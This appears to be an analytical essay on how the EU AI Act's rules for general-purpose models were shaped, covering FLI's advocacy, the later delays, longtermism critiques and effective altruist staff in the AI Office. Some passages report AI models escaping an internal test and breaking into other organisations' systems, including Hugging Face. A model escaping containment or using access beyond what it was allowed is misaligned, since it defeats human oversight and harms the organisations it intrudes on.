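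FLI argued for a single set of duties because it worried that if the law treated "foundation models" more strictly than chatbots sold directly to the public, developers would avoid the stricter class by no longer letting European companies build on their systems. This is a good objection to classifying models by business model, but it doesn't apply to a threshold based on compute or capability, which a developer can't escape by turning away customers. Without any such threshold, a start-up's modest model would have needed the same certificate as GPT-4.

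By November the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was asking for less. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* objected to exempting foundation models and called model cards and voluntary codes "weak substitutes" for regulation. It also praised existing proposals that "effectively balance innovation and safety", apparently meaning the tiered drafts then under discussion.

### What later incidents say about the demands

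Whether FLI's demands exceeded the evidence depends partly on which year's evidence is used. Legislators in 2023 were writing rules that would apply from 2025, so they had to rely on forecasts. FLI asked them to look beyond ChatGPT to systems "that can act" or plan over long periods. It cited chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules, and it warned that models could make cyberweapons cheap for small groups.

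That forecast has held up well on cyberattacks. By 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and the models of three leading developers had got into other organisations' systems, in OpenAI's case after escaping from an internal test. There is less evidence about biological and chemical weapons, and the evidence on cyberattacks does not prove that the forecast was right about them too.

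FLI's warnings fit these incidents much better than its remedies did. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems before any customer was involved, so customer checks would have made no difference. An auditor who had to approve the model before release might not have seen it yet. Like the legislators, FLI had focused on when a product reaches the market. Its request that developers tell the AI Office about systems still under development was the most relevant, but advance notice alone would not have contained the models.

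The Act suits these cases better than FLI's proposal in one respect, because it covers systemic risks from a model's "development". If the courts agree with the Commission that development includes internal testing, this coverage will be more useful than several of the provisions FLI asked for and did not get.

### Did the model rules turn governments against the Act?

The claim about a backlash starts from a real dispute over general-purpose models, which nearly sank the whole law in November 2023. An essay in Social Europe described the talks as "severely derailed". But this dispute would explain the later delays only if safety demands caused the governments' revolt, the governments remained hostile after the deal, and that hostility influenced what they later chose to postpone.

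None of these explanations fits the record well. The three governments rejected binding duties for ordinary models as well as the safety tier, and the draft they rejected was much milder than FLI's July paper. If FLI had asked for less, Mistral and Aleph Alpha would still have had reason to object to Spain's text. Social Europe blames lobbying by technology companies, which leaves out the governments' own industrial ambitions but at least fits what they asked for.

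The governments then approved the Act unanimously in February 2024. The push for simplification grew later that year, and Hacker and colleagues link it to Draghi's report and wider worries about competitiveness. In 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules, which the Commission had drafted in 2021, but kept the dates of the model rules. Governments that resented the model rules would surely have postponed those first.

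The hardest fight over the amendments was about whether to move the AI requirements for products covered by 12 laws out of the Act, and it had nothing to do with general-purpose models either. Parliament's negotiator Arba Kokalari called it "a major battle" and said many European companies had complained about confusing rules for machines, Agence Europe reported.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* suggests a simpler explanation for the delays. If legislators are willing to reopen a law before it applies, companies can treat its implementation as a second chance to weaken whatever they dislike. Companies have this incentive with any rule that is expensive to follow.

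Indirect effects are harder to rule out, but the argument over models doesn't seem to have used up time that the standards bodies needed. The Act counted most of its deadlines from its entry into force, so an earlier law would have brought earlier deadlines, and the standards bodies would still have had about two years.

The work that followed adoption is a more plausible source of delay. In his slides, Mazzini counts more than 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission to carry out or oversee. Officials who spent the first half of 2025 rescuing the Code could not write guidelines on high-risk systems at the same time. The damage may have been limited, because the Commission lists "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety" as separate units of the AI Office, and outside bodies write the technical standards. No public record shows how much staff time the Code took from other work.

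The model rules also reduced goodwill toward the Act. Kroet and Genovese reported that guidance for model developers was not ready in time and that several companies, including Google, wanted a grace period to comply with the Code. The start-ups that called for a pause in June 2025 cited the late Code as an example of how the law was unfinished. This probably made it easier to argue for a general delay. By September, however, Draghi thought the Code had made things clearer, and he asked only for a pause in the high-risk rules.

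Of the indirect ways the model rules could have contributed to the backlash, American pressure deserves the most attention. The rules fell mainly on American companies and gave the US government a reason to care about the Act. In March 2025, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that legislators who had shaped the law feared the Commission would water down the model rules to appease American companies and President Trump. But the backlash claim does not look strong, because the Trump administration won no delay to those rules and its complaints about European technology law covered much more than AI. At most, the evidence supports the view that the model rules helped make it easier for European governments to postpone something else.

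The Act's duties on model developers may also have reduced the pressure to delay the high-risk rules. The hiring firm needs its supplier's documentation to meet those rules. Without the duties on model developers, downstream firms would have had a stronger case in 2025 that they couldn't comply.

### Did catastrophe crowd out fundamental rights?

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members are longtermists, who think that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today, perhaps the highest one. Because human extinction would end that future, longtermists give a lot of attention to its possible causes, including AI.

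CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) attacks this reasoning as a basis for policy. Officials normally give a future harm less weight than a present one, a practice called discounting:

weight today = size of the harm ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a loss of €1 million in 100 years counts as about €52,000 today. The CEPS essay says that longtermists in effect set the rate to zero, so the full million counts. Future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so without discounting, the worst imaginable outcome for them outweighs everything else. The essay argues that longtermists therefore ignore other threats, such as pandemics and climate change, and how AI might help against them. It adds that they cannot weigh survival against education, jobs or a healthy environment.

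This is a reasonable warning about making one remote danger the only goal, but it confuses when a harm would happen with how likely it is. Someone who gives future lives full weight can still multiply a harm by its probability and conclude that some unlikely dangers deserve little money. The Act's safety duties also do not depend on longtermism. If a criminal gang might use a model to shut down hospitals three years from now, discounting at 3 per cent a year reduces the weight of that harm by only about 8 per cent. The case for testing the model then depends on how likely the attack is and what the tests cost.

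The CEPS essay concluded that EU regulators had not been "swayed by the alarmism", and it did not claim that longtermists had captured the Act. Two months before the essay, Renda had congratulated the regulators on ignoring effective altruism. The essay was partly a warning to countries that had not yet regulated AI.

Other critics do see an effect on the law. *AI Safety* (2024), an academic paper, notes that the 2021 draft used "safety" mostly for the safety of people, alongside health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, it argues, the word referred more to the safety of the AI, and people had "taken a backseat". Its source for the later usage is a Parliament press release. The law itself kept the 2021 rules on high-risk systems, which are about people's health, safety and rights, and added the model rules to them.

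In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of the rights group AlgorithmWatch makes the most suspicious version of the argument, that AI companies talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives who signed the pause letter then paused. Von der Leyen echoed the executives' language in September 2023, praised voluntary rules in the same speech and, "a few months later", pushed to weaken the Act.

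The chronology is wrong, because two months after the speech the Commission was trying to save binding duties on the most capable models, and it did not propose to loosen the Act until November 2025. The companies' behaviour also counts against the theory. If talk of catastrophe was meant to protect developers from regulation, it backfired in Brussels, where it helped to produce duties that Google and Meta then fought. Kayser-Bril is right, though, that executives had little to lose by signing a letter with no consequences.

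The fate of the rights groups' own demands is a better test. Shortly before the October 2023 trilogue, Amnesty International asked Parliament's negotiators to hold firm on policing, migration and national security in *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023). National governments opposed the negotiators on those subjects. In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a Council paper from the final talks that would have let the authorities use biometric data to sort people by race, religion or political opinion if those traits had a direct link to a specific crime. Nobody has shown that safety advocates supported anything like this.

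The push for model rules may still have set rights groups back indirectly, since one reporter's account of the deal suggests that Parliament gave way on facial recognition in return for those rules. But the rules also included duties that rights groups and authors had asked for, so rights groups would have gained something from that trade too.

FLI was an ally of the rights groups for much of the negotiation. In *AMA*, a January 2022 question-and-answer session on an effective altruism forum, Brakel and Uuk openly listed existential risk from AI as one of their two priorities in Europe. They also said that they had backed a statement on the Act, largely about discrimination, by the digital-rights network EDRi, and that near-term and long-term concerns could "go hand in hand". Near the end of the talks, FLI signed a letter on human rights in the Act, published by the campaign group Avaaz.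 Other signatories included the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and Corporate Europe Observatory.

The forum posts also help explain why FLI's early papers for legislators said so little about catastrophe. The group gave different audiences different reasons for the same rules. It did not hide its main concern, but a legislator who read only the papers could have underestimated it.

### Effective altruism in the AI Office

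The dispute over priorities has moved from the law to the people who enforce it. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism and that the movement's view of risk was gaining influence. It contrasted this view with an older tradition of AI ethics based on human rights.

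The links are unsurprising, because people who had spent years studying how to test dangerous models were likely to apply for jobs testing them, and few others had the experience. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, recommends the Office in its jobs board entry *European Union, AI Office* as a place to help advanced AI go well. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed* (2026) announced that Mazeika, who has worked on catastrophic risks, had taken one of the 60 seats on the Scientific Panel.

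Pisonero Hernández reported that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This suggests that the Commission was not hiring people for their philosophy alone, but it does not answer Bertuzzi, because a cybersecurity expert can also be an effective altruist.

A shared outlook matters if it changes what officials do. The unit cannot decide by itself that discrimination is unimportant, because the Code requires developers to consider it among other possible systemic risks. But it can choose which weak risk assessments to challenge. If it questioned every gap in a company's work on bioweapons and ignored the same gaps on discrimination, that would prove the critics right. The Office's first formal requests suggest the opposite, since it sent copyright questions to more companies than safety questions. But a different unit may have written the copyright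 questions, and the companies' answers are not public.

The Commission could reduce the suspicion with little effort by publishing what it asks developers about each kind of risk. It could also recruit more specialists in discrimination and manipulation, who would be useful regardless of what their colleagues believe about the distant future.

### The charge that advocates won too little

Some critics think the final rules require too little of developers. The Centre for Future Generations found serious loopholes in the rules for the most capable models and doubted that the EU would have the capacity to enforce those rules. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had succeeded in making the Code much weaker than it could have been.

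Safety advocates did not get compulsory approval before release or a fixed limit on acceptable risk, and only the voluntary Code requires outside evaluation. No one had settled whether the law covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Whether safety advocates won too little depends on what the EU could have enforced. A licensing system run by about forty people would either have delayed releases for months or approved them without proper review. The gap on internal models is a stronger complaint, because a few clear sentences in the law could have closed it without extra laboratories.

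### Whose rules were they?

FLI had influence before ChatGPT was released. In November 2022, NEWS.am relayed a Politico report that the group's three-person Brussels team had shaped some of the Act's most disputed parts, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, called the team "rather pragmatic" and praised its legal and technical knowledge, though he found it "sometimes a bit too worried about technology".

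But safety advocates did not necessarily cause the outcomes they supported. FLI, rights groups, small businesses and the Council all supported the duty to inform downstream companies, so it would probably have survived without any one of them. Authors and artists were mainly responsible for the copyright rules. Safety research had the most influence on the upper tier, particularly the concern with loss of control and weapons. Even there, FLI had asked for one set of duties for everyone, while Microsoft wanted to regulate only the most capable models. Agence Europe's first report on the December deal described the outcome as close to the Commission's own compromise proposal.

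FLI, a small group with good arguments but no votes, predictably needed allies. It mostly succeeded when it had them and failed when it stood nearly alone, as it did on certification for every general-purpose system.

Without FLI, legislators would probably still have written rules for models. Researchers at Cambridge and Valencia described the gap within a week of FLI doing so in August 2021, and the AI Now coalition pressed for duties on developers in 2023 for its own reasons. But the rules might have covered loss of control less, and the Council's exemption for developers would have had one fewer opponent.

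ChatGPT made a bigger difference. Without it, Parliament would have had less reason to go beyond the Council's approach, and the Act might have passed with duties that took effect only after an impact assessment. That would have met Mazzini's and Renda's main objection, but it would also have left the most important decisions to a Commission that, by 2025, had promised to cut red tape.

If legislators had left general-purpose models for a separate law, the EU would most likely have had no rules for them in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Commission would then have faced demands for emergency legislation, with as much alarm as in 2023 and even less time to assess the legislation.
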